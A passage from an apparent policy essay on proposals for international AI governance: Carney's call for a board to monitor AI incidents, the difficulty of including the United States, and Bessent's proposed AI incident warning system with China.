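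The plan is still vague. Carney told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that countries could start by finding ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that reports of the speech did not explain who would organise the work or how countries would take part.

Membership is a bigger difficulty. The Financial Stability Board includes the United States, and its members regulate the banks they discuss. A technology board without the United States would have no authority over the developers that build most frontier models. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa at which policy specialists favoured a coalition of "middle powers", potentially led by Canada. One speaker doubted that a call from Carney to pause AI development would have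 any effect. The EU's large market could give the board more influence, but the US government might then see it as another way of regulating American companies from abroad.

A board limited to incident warnings would have a better chance of American support. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose to China a warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). An administration willing to exchange warnings with its main rival can't easily object in principle to exchanging them with Canada and Europe. It could still prefer to exchange them country by country, which would keep Washington in control of what it shares and leave smaller allies to negotiate alone.
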